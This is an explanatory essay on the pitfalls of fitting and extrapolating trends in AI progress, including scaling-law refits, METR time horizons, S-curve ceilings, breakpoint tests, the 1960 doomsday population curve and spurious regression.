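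The error range was further off than the estimate. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported that $a$ lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues found a range about 50 times as wide, and calculated that the original one would have required around 600,000 training runs. One of Hoffmann's lead authors later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made them so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. The error range came from refitting the formula to many random resamples of the data, as is usual, but the program hardly moved from its starting values each time, so the resamples all gave similar estimates. Separately, the published paper had rounded $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28, which alone raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

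*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) reports a second reconstruction, which also produced a range more than 40 times as wide as the original. It put $a$ at about 0.50, so the advice to grow model and data together still held, even though the fit behind one of the three arguments for it was wrong.

The forecast remains uncertain even when the fitting program works correctly. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and searched for other values of the five constants that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's answer. They then extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. Depending on the set, the curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute they predicted was needed to reach the same loss. Some of this difference arose because the standard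 procedure had missed the best fit, but in a simulated example, two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of 75.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) relies on an estimate that the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, increasing compute by those factors would take four years for 300, and between two and three and a half years for 14 to 146.

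### From loss to ability

Most people want to forecast what a model will be able to do rather than its loss, and a lower loss does not always improve the model's score on a particular test. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Only 18 of the tests (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement in scores as loss fell. On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got steadily worse.

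The trend could also depend on which text the researchers used to measure loss. On a question-answering test called CoQA, models trained on one collection of text improved sooner than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but later when they measured it on computer code. In another case, a trend was missing only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, and a study with a wider range found it. Lourie and colleagues drew on just two earlier projects, and they say better techniques may solve some of these problems.

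There has been some progress since. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that uses the loss on individual tokens, and reports that it beat logistic scaling laws by 44% at predicting accuracy on 66 tasks. It also notes that averages over many tasks follow much smoother curves than single tasks do, which favours broad measures such as METR's. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) calls the results in this area mixed, but cites a finding that loss tracks ability across model sizes and designs, provided the training data stays the same. A company can sometimes meet that condition when predicting its own next model, but it won't hold for a five-year forecast of the whole industry, because developers keep changing their data.

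### Calendar time or effective compute?

AI forecasters face a choice much like the one between Moore's and Wright's laws. METR plots progress against release dates, and the main alternative is effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by a factor for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, effective compute triples for the same amount of training compute.

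*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues for plotting progress against effective compute instead of time. Spending, chip production and energy supply cannot keep growing at their recent rates forever, and a slowdown in their growth would bend the trend over time downward, while AI systems that speed up AI research would bend it upward. Extending a straight line over time accounts for neither effect. The model therefore converts METR's trend into one against effective compute, then simulates how fast effective compute will grow.

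Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do. Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ training compute and $A$ the factor for better algorithms. Then

$$\frac{d\ln Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(\frac{d\ln C}{dt} + \frac{d\ln A}{dt}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in the horizon for each 1% rise in effective compute. They assume that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and that compute limits how many they can run. The growth of $A$ then also depends on the growth of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the horizon, and a doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

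OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute will grow at about the past rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. On this path, AI systems reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because that milestone comes later in the trend and more of the growth needed to reach it happens during the slow period.

OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons both grew exponentially from 2018 to 2025, at nearly the same rate, so a trend against compute and a trend against time fit that history equally well. This is the weakness Sahal identified. Whitfill and colleagues looked for better evidence in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in compute but use the same algorithms. Horizons rose with compute along a fairly straight line on logarithmic axes, with $\gamma$ at about 0.45, so ten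 times the compute gives nearly three times the horizon. This shows that compute matters when the date and the algorithms hardly change. But the evidence covers only two families, most of the horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top. If that flattening is real, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

Compute may also not be the only limit on research. Adding human researchers to the formula makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research could make a much larger difference. Whitfill and colleagues assume that such systems cannot accelerate progress through better software alone, while the AI Futures model allows for that possibility.

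Forecasters also cannot measure effective compute directly. A company can count the chips it used, but it has to infer the contribution of better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply effective compute by about 3.5 a year, with a 95% range of 2 to 37. This factor may also differ between large and small models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that it is the same for both when estimating algorithmic progress, but acknowledges that this could be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* argues that it differs, because some of the most important innovations help large models far more than small ones. On that view, much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress results from growing compute budgets, so a compute slowdown would do more damage to AI progress.

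People who prefer to plot progress against time can accept that a collapse in investment would break the trend. They argue that smaller changes tend to cancel out, as when ideas become harder to find but research tools improve. They cite chips, where an informal comparison suggests that the date predicts progress better than the industry's yearly revenue and investment do. Plotting against time also avoids the need to forecast whatever drives progress, and errors in such forecasts have been large. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of human-level AI and a later model by Tom Davidson both relied on projections of effective compute. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a 2025 review by John Crox, who found that both had underestimated its yearly growth. Updating the figures in Davidson's model moves its date from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

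The shape of the curve is just as uncertain when progress is plotted against computing power. Thomas Kwa, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), points out that one of the AI Futures model's 33 parameters sets whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the last. Changing it can move the date at which AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project has since listed disagreement over this parameter among the "huge weaknesses" of its method. Kwa's own model has eight parameters and leaves out time horizons, but it still needs a compute forecast. He assumes that compute grows 2.6 times a year until 2029 and that its growth gradually slows afterwards.

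For a forecast of the next year or two, time is a better axis than compute as long as developers keep expanding compute at the usual rate, because both axes then give much the same answer and using time requires fewer guesses. Plotting against time is hard to defend for forecasts of the 2030s. A straight line against time assumes that compute will keep growing as it has or that something else will make up the difference, and OpenAI's own projections already contradict the first assumption.

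## Choosing the curve and the years to fit

After choosing both axes, a forecaster has to decide which curve to use and which years to fit it to. Moore and METR fitted straight lines on a logarithmic axis, which assumes exponential growth. The table compares the exponential curve with four common alternatives. In the formulas, $y$ is the quantity, $t$ is time, and the other letters are free parameters, the numbers adjusted to fit the data.

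| Curve | Formula | Free parameters | Shape on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $y = a\,e^{kt}$ | 2 | Straight line |
| Logistic | $y = \dfrac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$ | 3 | Straight at first, then bends over to a flat ceiling |
| Gompertz | $y = L\,e^{-b e^{-kt}}$ | 3 | Bends from the start, towards a flat ceiling |
| Hyperbolic | $y = \dfrac{a}{t_c - t}$ | 2 | Bends upward and becomes vertical at $t_c$ |
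| Line with one change of slope | $\ln y = a + bt + c\max(0,\,t-t_b)$ | 4 | Two straight pieces that meet at $t_b$ |

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases in proportion to its size, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. Its growth rate $k$, which is the slope on a logarithmic axis, stays constant.

The logistic curve adds a limit to growth. Verhulst developed it for populations, which cannot keep growing indefinitely (Cusset, 1991, *Les modeles sigmoides en biologie vegetale*). Its proportional growth rate is $k(1 - y/L)$, where $L$ is the ceiling, so the rate falls as $y$ approaches $L$. An epidemic can behave like this, because each infected person meets fewer and fewer people who can still catch the disease. The inflection point, where the curve stops steepening on a linear axis, is at half the ceiling.

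A Gompertz curve has a ceiling too, but its growth rate falls by the same percentage in every period, however far the curve is from that ceiling. It suits a process that slows with age, such as the growth of an organism. Its inflection point comes earlier, at about 37% of the ceiling.

Hyperbolic growth is superexponential, meaning that its doubling time keeps shrinking. The growth rate is $y/a$, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes a year, the next two take six months and three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into two years. The curve therefore reaches infinity at the date $t_c$. No real quantity can do that, so the curve can only describe growth until something interrupts it. Forecasters have applied it to world population, arguing that more people produce more inventions, and AI systems that speed up AI research could have a similar effect.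 Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which compares eight curves, adds a constant to the formula, giving it three parameters.

A line with one change of slope suits a process whose driver changes once and permanently, for example when developers adopt a better training method. The slope is $b$ before the break date $t_b$ and $b + c$ after it. Moore's 1975 forecast, in which doubling slowed from once a year to once every two years, had roughly this shape.

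### Why a ceiling is invisible early on

A forecaster who suspects a ceiling would like to know its height before growth slows. The logistic formula shows why this is so difficult. Far below the ceiling, the curve is almost identical to the exponential $E = L\,e^{k(t-t_0)}$. Putting $E$ into the logistic formula gives

$$\frac{1}{y} = \frac{1}{E} + \frac{1}{L}$$

and multiplying by $y$ and rearranging gives

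$$\frac{E-y}{E} = \frac{y}{L}$$

A logistic curve falls below its own early exponential by a fraction equal to the share of the ceiling it has already reached. At 1% of the ceiling the gap is 1%, and at 10% it is 10%.

On a base-2 logarithmic axis, a 10% gap is a drop of 0.15, which is smaller than two of the five residuals from Moore's line. Nobody will notice it in data that scatter by a factor of two, and METR's measurements are about that rough. *Time Horizon 1.1* estimates 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a range of 170 to 729 minutes, from about half the estimate to more than twice it. Even a system at half the ceiling, where the gap has grown to a factor of two, would be hard to tell from one still on the exponential.

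Fitting a curve to many points averages out some of this noise, but the older points help little. The gap halves with every doubling further back, so almost all the information about the ceiling is in the last few measurements. The warning also comes late, because a logistic curve climbs from 10% to 50% of its ceiling in 3.2 of its early doubling times, or about fourteen months at METR's 131 days per doubling.

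Perfect measurements would help only if growth were exactly logistic, in which case three of them would determine the curve's three parameters. In *Sigmoids behaving badly*, Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) describe a family of S-shaped curves that grow purely exponentially up to half the ceiling and slow only after that. Curves with different ceilings are identical before growth slows, so even infinitely many perfect measurements from that period could not tell them apart. New products may spread this way. Early sales all go to enthusiasts, and if most buyers behave differently, those sales cannot be used to predict when growth will slow or where it will stop.

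### How far a fitted ceiling can move

A program set to fit a curve with a ceiling will still report one. For example, the last two steps between Moore's five points from 1959 to 1965 are a little smaller than a doubling, so a logistic curve fitted to their logarithms by least squares levels off at about 370 components. Adding the 1966 and 1967 chips from the same collection changes the result completely.

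| Chips fitted | Ceiling of the best-fitting logistic curve |
|---|---|
| 1959 to 1965 | about 370 components |
| 1959 to 1966 | about 1,500 components |
| 1959 to 1967 | none |

The first logistic curve fitted slightly better than the straight line of exponential growth, with squared residuals adding up to 0.081 compared with 0.093, so the quality of the fit gave no reason to reject it. A logistic curve can never fit worse, because with an extremely high ceiling it is practically an exponential. Once the chip for 1967 is included, the straight line fits better than any curve with a ceiling. By 1975, on Moore's own count, the industry had reached 32,000 components on a chip.

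The type of S-curve matters as much as the data. Suppose three yearly measurements are 10, 20 and 38. A logistic curve and a Gompertz curve can both pass exactly through them, but the logistic levels off at 200 and the Gompertz at about 117,000. The logarithmic growth rate fell by 7.4% from the first yearly interval to the second. The Gompertz curve assumes it will keep falling by 7.4% a year, while the logistic curve assumes it will fall by a larger percentage each year as the quantity grows. If the third measurement had been 40, neither curve would have had a ceiling.

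Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured the uncertainty by running about 35,000 fits on simulated data with known ceilings. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve's range, and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the true ceiling will be within 20% of the fitted value with 90% confidence. Modis gave the confidence as 95% when he restated the result in 2007. With either figure, the logistic curve looks dependable only once growth has reached the inflection point, and only with measurements far more precise than METR's.

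Before that, fitted ceilings are usually too low. Modis (2007) reports in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that, in his experience of at least 15,000 fits to historical data, fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as possible. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling. His forecast for the number of American Nobel laureates was still 18% too low ten years later, though he notes that this was within the error he expected.

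Sandberg and colleagues found the same bias in early fits, which tend to put the ceiling at about twice the current level and the inflection point close to the present. When they repeatedly fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic, the estimated inflection point kept moving later with the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. They recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a lower limit in most cases. In one of their examples, a COVID-19 forecast published in July 2020 predicted a peak that October and 14 million infections worldwide. By September 2021, when they were writing, there had been at least ten times as many.

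Another of their experiments looks more encouraging than it is. They took five noisy measurements from the lower half of a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling, and repeated this 500 times. The estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the growth rate was known in advance. But the method started by assuming that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a range that averages 1, so it would have been right on average without any data.

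Knowing why growth should stop is more useful than a better fitting program. Modis wants a reason to expect an S-curve, which would be that something multiplies and competes for a limited resource. In an epidemic, the size of the population sets at least an upper limit on infections. Time horizons have no obvious equivalent, since their definition doesn't limit how long a task can be.

Even a visible slowdown does not prove that there is a ceiling. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model to Spain's COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020, about two weeks into a strict lockdown, when growth was clearly slowing. In their model, a strong lockdown makes the number of active cases peak, while a weaker one moves the epidemic onto a slower exponential, and both slow growth at first. Only 26% of the parameter values compatible with the data led to a peak. Active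 cases did peak around 18 April, but the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March, so the peak does not show that the 26% was wrong. Castro and colleagues then applied the same method to error-free simulated data from an epidemic that the lockdown would not stop. A wide range of futures still fitted the data, and the method gave the lockdown a 3% chance of succeeding.

### One series, three doubling times

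On a log scale, the Spanish model's shift to a slower exponential is a single change in the slope of a line. AI progress may have sped up instead, which makes the choice of years very important. *Time Horizon 1.1* lists doubling times for three periods. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The forecast for a year later is that horizon multiplied by $2^{365/T}$, where $T$ is the doubling time in days.

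| Data fitted | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 93 hours |

All three rows use the same starting point and type of curve, but the longest forecast in the table is nearly five times the shortest. After two years, the shortest forecast is 70 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work, and the longest is about 1,600 hours, or more than nine months.

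The error range for one fit does not cover this disagreement. METR's range for the doubling time since 2023 is 107 to 161 days, which gives a horizon of 26 to 57 hours after one year. The forecasts from the other two periods, 19 and 93 hours, both fall outside that range. METR's range accounts for how the estimate could vary with the choice of tasks, but not with the choice of starting year.

The growth rate fitted to the shortest period also depends the most on which tasks are used. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would take Opus 4.5 from 320 minutes to 54 hours in a year, instead of 93 hours. The fit since 2024 uses at most ten of the leading systems in the new set, and METR's table gives no error range for it.

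The next system, Claude Opus 4.6, came out ten weeks after Opus 4.5, when the three rates implied a horizon of between 7 and 9½ hours. Estimates of its horizon from METR's different analyses range from 5 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours, so all three rates are consistent with the result.

### Testing for a change of slope

Whether to include the older years depends on whether the slope has really changed. This is simplest to test when the forecaster has a reason, independent of the data, to expect a change on a particular date. The forecaster fits a single line and a line whose slope changes on that date, then compares how well they fit. The manual for *estat sbknown*, a command in the statistics program Stata, gives the standard test statistics for a break at a known date. In large samples they follow a chi-squared distribution if the slope has not changed, so with one extra coefficient a value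 above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time.

That threshold is too low for a forecaster who has looked at the plot first. Random scatter nearly always makes some stretch of a straight trend look steeper than the rest, and the forecaster will pick the most striking date. Testing ten independent dates, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

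Economists have dealt with this by testing every plausible date and comparing the largest test statistic with the values it would take if the slope had never changed. Hansen (2001), in *The New Econometrics of Structural Change*, reviews these methods and uses them to date changes in American labour productivity. The tests also respond to gradual changes in slope, so a positive result does not have to mean a sudden break. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* likewise looked for a single breakpoint in AI progress, and Epoch AI concedes in its summary of the paper that real accelerations may be more continuous.

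Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* applies a simpler search to its Capabilities Index, where steady progress is a straight line without taking logarithms. Epoch used the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 break dates, excluding the first and last tenth of the period, and chose the one with the smallest squared residuals, 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year at that date.

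Epoch used two scores, the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria (AIC and BIC), to judge whether the extra parameters were worthwhile. Each score combines the misfit with a penalty for every parameter, and lower is better. Allowing the slope to change reduced AIC from 48.8 to 43.6 and BIC from 50.4 to 47.0. When Epoch randomly resampled its data 2,000 times, the line with a change of slope had the better AIC in 90% of cases and the better BIC in about 80%.

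These scores probably overstate the evidence for a break. Epoch counted the break date as one parameter, although choosing the best of 5,000 dates lets a curve fit chance patterns more easily than adjusting a slope does. Before penalties, the change of slope improved the fit by about 9 points on the BIC scale. With 17 data points, BIC adds 2.8 points per parameter, or 5.7 for the two extra ones. If the break date had counted as three parameters instead of one, the penalty would have been 11.3 and the single line would have scored better. Acceleration is still the more likely interpretation of Epoch's data, but the evidence is not overwhelming.

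The date is less certain than the acceleration. Epoch's 90% range for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times. For METR's time horizons, Epoch found a speed-up of 40% in October 2024. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, also analysed METR's data but put the change in February or March 2024. Refitting that curve many times with some points left out gave a range of break dates, the middle 90% of which ran from the beginning of 2023 to the spring of 2024.

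The post also reports that a change of slope usually had the better BIC when a random fifth of the points was left out, which shows that no single point is responsible for the result. This check can't correct for METR having already noticed the steeper slope in the same series. Another commenter considered BIC arbitrary and proposed stating odds in advance, for example four to one in favour of a single line, and then updating them on the data. Epoch's results for its index favour the break by a factor of 5.7, so someone who started with those odds would end at about 1.4 to one in favour of the break.

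When the cause of a change in trend is known, a forecaster can split the data by that cause instead of searching for a date. The obvious candidate here is reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. In a later analysis, Epoch AI split the index by type of model and found that the best reasoning models had gained 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models. Because the two groups overlap in time, this comparison is more informative than one between earlier and later years. In February 2025 the best non-reasoning model, GPT-4.5, scored 137.6, while o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier.

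The explanation does not fit perfectly because, according to the LessWrong post, several non-reasoning models were already on the faster trend before o1-preview came out. Commenters on the post suggested that developers had started using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers, before they released models that reason at length. People also proposed reasoning models as the cause only after seeing the acceleration, so the split deserves less confidence than one predicted beforehand.

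A change of slope can also depend on the unit of measurement, because of the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. The leading systems crossed this stretch between 2023 and the end of 2024. If their ability rose steadily, their corrected horizons would rise sharply in those years and then more slowly, while their ability scores would show no change of slope.

### Few recent points or many old ones

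Leaving out old data makes the slope less certain. The standard error of a fitted slope is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the typical size of the residuals and the sum is the one that Moore's slope was divided by, the squared distances of the dates from their average. If the points are evenly spaced, halving the period halves their number and also halves their distances from the average. The sum becomes eight times smaller, and the standard error rises by a factor of 2.8.

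Keeping old data can instead bias the forecast if the growth rate has changed. Suppose the true rate rose from two doublings a year to three halfway through the series. A single line through all the points would have a slope of 2.5 doublings a year. Extending that slope from the latest system would give a forecast 29% too low after one year and 50% too low after two. Adding more points at the same dates would narrow the error range around 2.5 but would not move the estimate closer to 3.

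Starting the fit in 2023 is a reasonable compromise for forecasting METR's series one year ahead. It leaves out the three oldest systems, which METR never tested on the new tasks, and keeps more points than starting in 2024. But 2023 was chosen after seeing the data, so the forecasts from the other periods should appear beside the 37-hour forecast.

The older data matter more in a forecast for the 2030s. A fit that starts in 2024 assumes that the current rate will last, but the rate has probably changed at least once since 2019. Although that history is too short to show how often the rate changes, it is a reason to expect another change within ten years.

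## Why a close fit proves little by itself

Forecasters often defend a curve by pointing out how closely it fits the data. *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science* in November 1960, is a famous warning against this argument. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. Under their formula, the population would become infinite in late 2026.

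They had a reason for choosing this curve. Crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle, but people communicate and cooperate, so the three supposed that a larger population would cope better with hazards and grow faster. If the growth rate is proportional to $N^{1/k}$, where $N$ is the number of people, then

$$N = \frac{K}{(t_0 - t)^{k}}$$

and the population becomes infinite at the date $t_0$. Least squares gave a $t_0$ of 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years, with $K = 1.79 \times 10^{11}$ and $k = 0.990$. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%. Because $k$ is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half the time left before $t_0$, which is 34 years from 1960 but less than six years from 2016.

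In *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen calls the exact day a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the error range was eleven years wide. The curve predicted world population well for about three decades. The table compares the curve with the dates when world population passed round numbers, taken from Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026).

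| Year | 1960 curve (billions) | World population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8 |

Sources differ slightly on when population fell behind the curve. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) gives a date around 1993, while Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, shows population still ahead of the curve in 1994. On November 13, 2026, the world population was about 8.3 billion.

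Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right", because population growth peaked in the early 1960s. The economic demographer Dean Spears explained in the same article that population had grown mainly because more children survived. Falling mortality cannot drive growth forever, and parents usually have smaller families when they expect their children to live.

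Nobody could have inferred any of this from the 7%. Pielke (2026) argues in *Doomsday Friday* that nobody in 1960 could say whether 7% was good or bad, because nobody knew how accurate such forecasts usually were. Two curves can also be similar over the past and predict very different futures. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the formula and suggests moving doomsday to about 2100 and $k$ to 1.17, which also gives a reasonable fit by eye. With a suitable $K$, that curve stays within 20% of the original from the year 1 to 1958, but for 2020 it gives about 4.5 billion people, while the original gives 26.6 billion.

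Every curve of this type reaches infinity, so the data could determine only the date. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) reports that Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, concluded more generally that the way people build a model limits the results it can give.

### Any two rising series match

When a series rises steeply, the rise accounts for nearly all of its variation, so almost any smooth rising curve fitted to it has a high R².

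Replacing the date with another rising quantity can give about as close a fit. If a forecaster swaps the five years on Moore's graph for the world populations that the 1960 curve gives for those years, a straight line fits the logarithms of Moore's component counts with an R² of 0.994, compared with 0.996 for the dates. That line has a nonsensical slope of about 23 doublings in chip complexity for every extra billion people.

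A curve of the wrong shape can also have a high R². Suppose a quantity's growth rate rises steadily over ten years, from half a doubling a year to one and a half, and a forecaster measures the quantity every year without error. A straight line on a logarithmic axis fits the eleven measurements with an R² of 0.98, but its forecast for the following year is too low by a factor of 2.5.

A plot of the residuals reveals the mistake. The first two and the last two are positive, and the seven in between are negative. Residuals from a curve of the right shape would change sign irregularly. A forecaster who sees a single arch or trough in the residuals should change the curve, even if the R² is high.

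### Random walks that look like trends

A series can also look like a trend when it has no underlying curve at all. In a random walk, each value is the previous value plus a random shock:

$$X_t = X_{t-1} + a_t$$

Tossing a coin every year and moving one step up for heads or one step down for tails produces a random walk. Later steps don't tend to reverse earlier ones, so the series can wander far from its start and look like steady growth or decline, even though each step is as likely to go down as up. A random walk with drift adds the same fixed amount to every step, so it rises or falls on average.

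Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long, and fitted a straight line to each pair. The standard test for a relationship should give a false alarm 5% of the time, but it did so in about three-quarters of their 100 trials. They then tried to explain one random walk with several unrelated ones.

| Unrelated random walks used as explanation | False alarms | Average R² |
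|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.46 |
| 5 | 96% | 0.59 |

Statisticians call this spurious regression, and Whelan notes in *Spurious Regressions and Cointegration* that they have known about it since at least 1926. Collecting more data does not solve the problem because, according to course notes from Reed College, the test statistic for two unrelated random walks grows without limit as the series get longer, which makes the false relationship look more certain.

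A forecaster who fits a trend uses the date as the explanatory variable, and the date is not a random walk. Nelson and Kang (1983) found in *Pitfalls in the Use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression* that fitting a straight line over time to a random walk without drift gives an R² of about 0.44, regardless of the length of the series. The variance of the residuals is only about 14% of the variance of the original series. The two figures are compatible if the 14% is relative to the walk's variation around its starting point, for which theory gives 2/15, or about 13%. The usual tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one, and a common correction for correlated residuals only partly reduces this bias.

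An R² of 0.44 is far below the 0.996 of Moore's line, so a random walk without drift explains his data poorly. But if the walk has drift, with yearly steps that average one doubling and have a standard deviation of half a doubling, a line fitted to twenty years of data will typically have an R² of about 0.99. A forecaster therefore can't use R² to judge whether a series that has risen above its line will return to it. If the series is a random walk with drift, it has no tendency to return, so the forecast should start from the latest point, and the error range has to widen faster than it would for a series that does return.

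A long, slow wave in the residuals is a symptom of fitting a time trend to a random walk. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) found that these residuals seem to follow a cycle about 0.83 times as long as the data. With fifty years of data, the cycle would last about 41 years, and a forecaster could easily mistake it for a real boom and slump.

The check is to difference the data, which means analysing the change from each period to the next instead of the level. The changes in a random walk are just its shocks. When Granger and Newbold compared changes instead of levels, false alarms fell to between 2% and 10%, and the average R² fell to about zero. They also cite a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, based on the money supply and certain kinds of spending. Its R² was 0.99 for the levels and −0.03 for the changes. (R² can drop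 below zero when, as here, it includes a correction for the number of variables.)

Differencing would also have shown sooner that the doomsday curve was failing. Between 1974 and 1987, population grew by about 1.7% a year, while the curve rose by 2.2% a year. This was hard to see in a plot of population levels, because population was still above the curve in both years.

Moore's points hold up much better. Between successive chips from 1959 to 1967, the yearly gain stayed between 0.77 and 1.36 doublings. Differencing a series with an underlying trend leaves an average change well away from zero, although the changes are noisier than the levels, especially when measurements are rough. Granger and Newbold do not recommend differencing as a universal cure and suggest analysing both levels and changes.

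### Twenty points with the information of three

Successive residuals can be correlated even when the curve has the right shape and the series returns to it. A recession or an equipment shortage may hold a technology below its trend for several years in a row. The measurements from those years then mostly reflect the same event, but the usual formulas treat each as independent evidence.

How much information this removes depends on the correlation $\rho$ between each residual and the next. When a series is long, and the correlation fades by the same factor with each further step, $n$ points carry about as much information about an average as

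$$n\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. The loss for a slope is similar. If $\rho$ is 0.5, twenty points are worth about seven. If it is 0.8, they are worth two or three, and an error range calculated as if there were twenty will be much too narrow. Granger and Newbold made the same point without the formula. In a smooth series of about twenty values, they wrote, one more value adds very little information because it is so similar to the last.

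Several residuals in a row on the same side of the line are the symptom to look for. The Durbin–Watson statistic measures it:

$$d = \frac{\sum (e_t - e_{t-1})^2}{\sum e_t^2}$$

Here $e_t$ is the residual at time $t$. The value of $d$ is close to 2 when neighbouring residuals are unrelated and close to 0 when they barely change from one point to the next. The steadily accelerating series with an R² of 0.98 has a $d$ of 0.38. Moore's five points give about 2.5, which is no cause for concern, though five unevenly spaced points are too few for a real test.

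Estima, a statistics software company, credits Granger and Newbold with the rule of thumb that a relationship may be spurious if R² is larger than $d$. In their own paper, Granger and Newbold mention an equation with an R² of 0.99 and a $d$ of 0.093, and say that much less extreme cases can also be entirely spurious.

The number of points can also mislead when some of them largely repeat others. Von Foerster and his colleagues checked their population estimates for independence and dropped those they suspected of repeating another source. Filling in monthly values between yearly measurements gives twelve times as many points but no new information. In AI, one developer may release several models within a few months, built with much the same data and methods. If one is above the trend, the others probably are too. A forecaster can check how much this matters by keeping one model from each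 group and fitting the curve again.

### Totals and records

Some series are smooth because of how people calculate them. Suppose a factory makes 80, 130, 60, 120, 90, 140, 70, 110, 50 and 150 units in ten successive years. Output varies widely with almost no trend, and a straight line fitted to it has an R² of 0.01. The running total rises from 80 to 1,000, and a straight line fits it with an R² of 0.996, the same as Moore's.

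A running total tends to look smooth because it cannot fall unless something is subtracted from it, and each new year changes it by a smaller share. Plotting the yearly amounts instead (differencing) removes this effect. If they show no pattern, the smoothness came from adding them up.

This matters for Wright's law, which plots unit cost against cumulative production. Adding up production over time smooths out good and bad years, which partly explains the steady exponential growth that Nagy and colleagues found in cumulative production. The smoothing does not explain why costs fell, because unit cost is not a running total.

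Plots of AI progress often include only the models that set a new record when they came out. Epoch AI used 17 such models to look for a change of slope. Restricting a plot to records makes sense for a forecaster who wants to know what the best system will be able to do, but a series of records can never go down, even when progress has stopped.

If a hundred models have equal ability and their test scores differ only by chance, an average of about five will set a record, counting the first. A plot of those five will rise from left to right. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of half a doubling, the record will overstate true ability by a factor of about 1.7 after ten models and about 2.4 after a hundred.

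An error of this size cannot explain the main trend in AI. METR's time horizons have risen from 2 seconds to about 12 hours, which is more than 14 doublings, while the bias in the example grows by only half a doubling between the tenth model and the hundredth. But half a doubling can noticeably change a slope fitted to one or two years of data, especially if the number of models tested is growing quickly.

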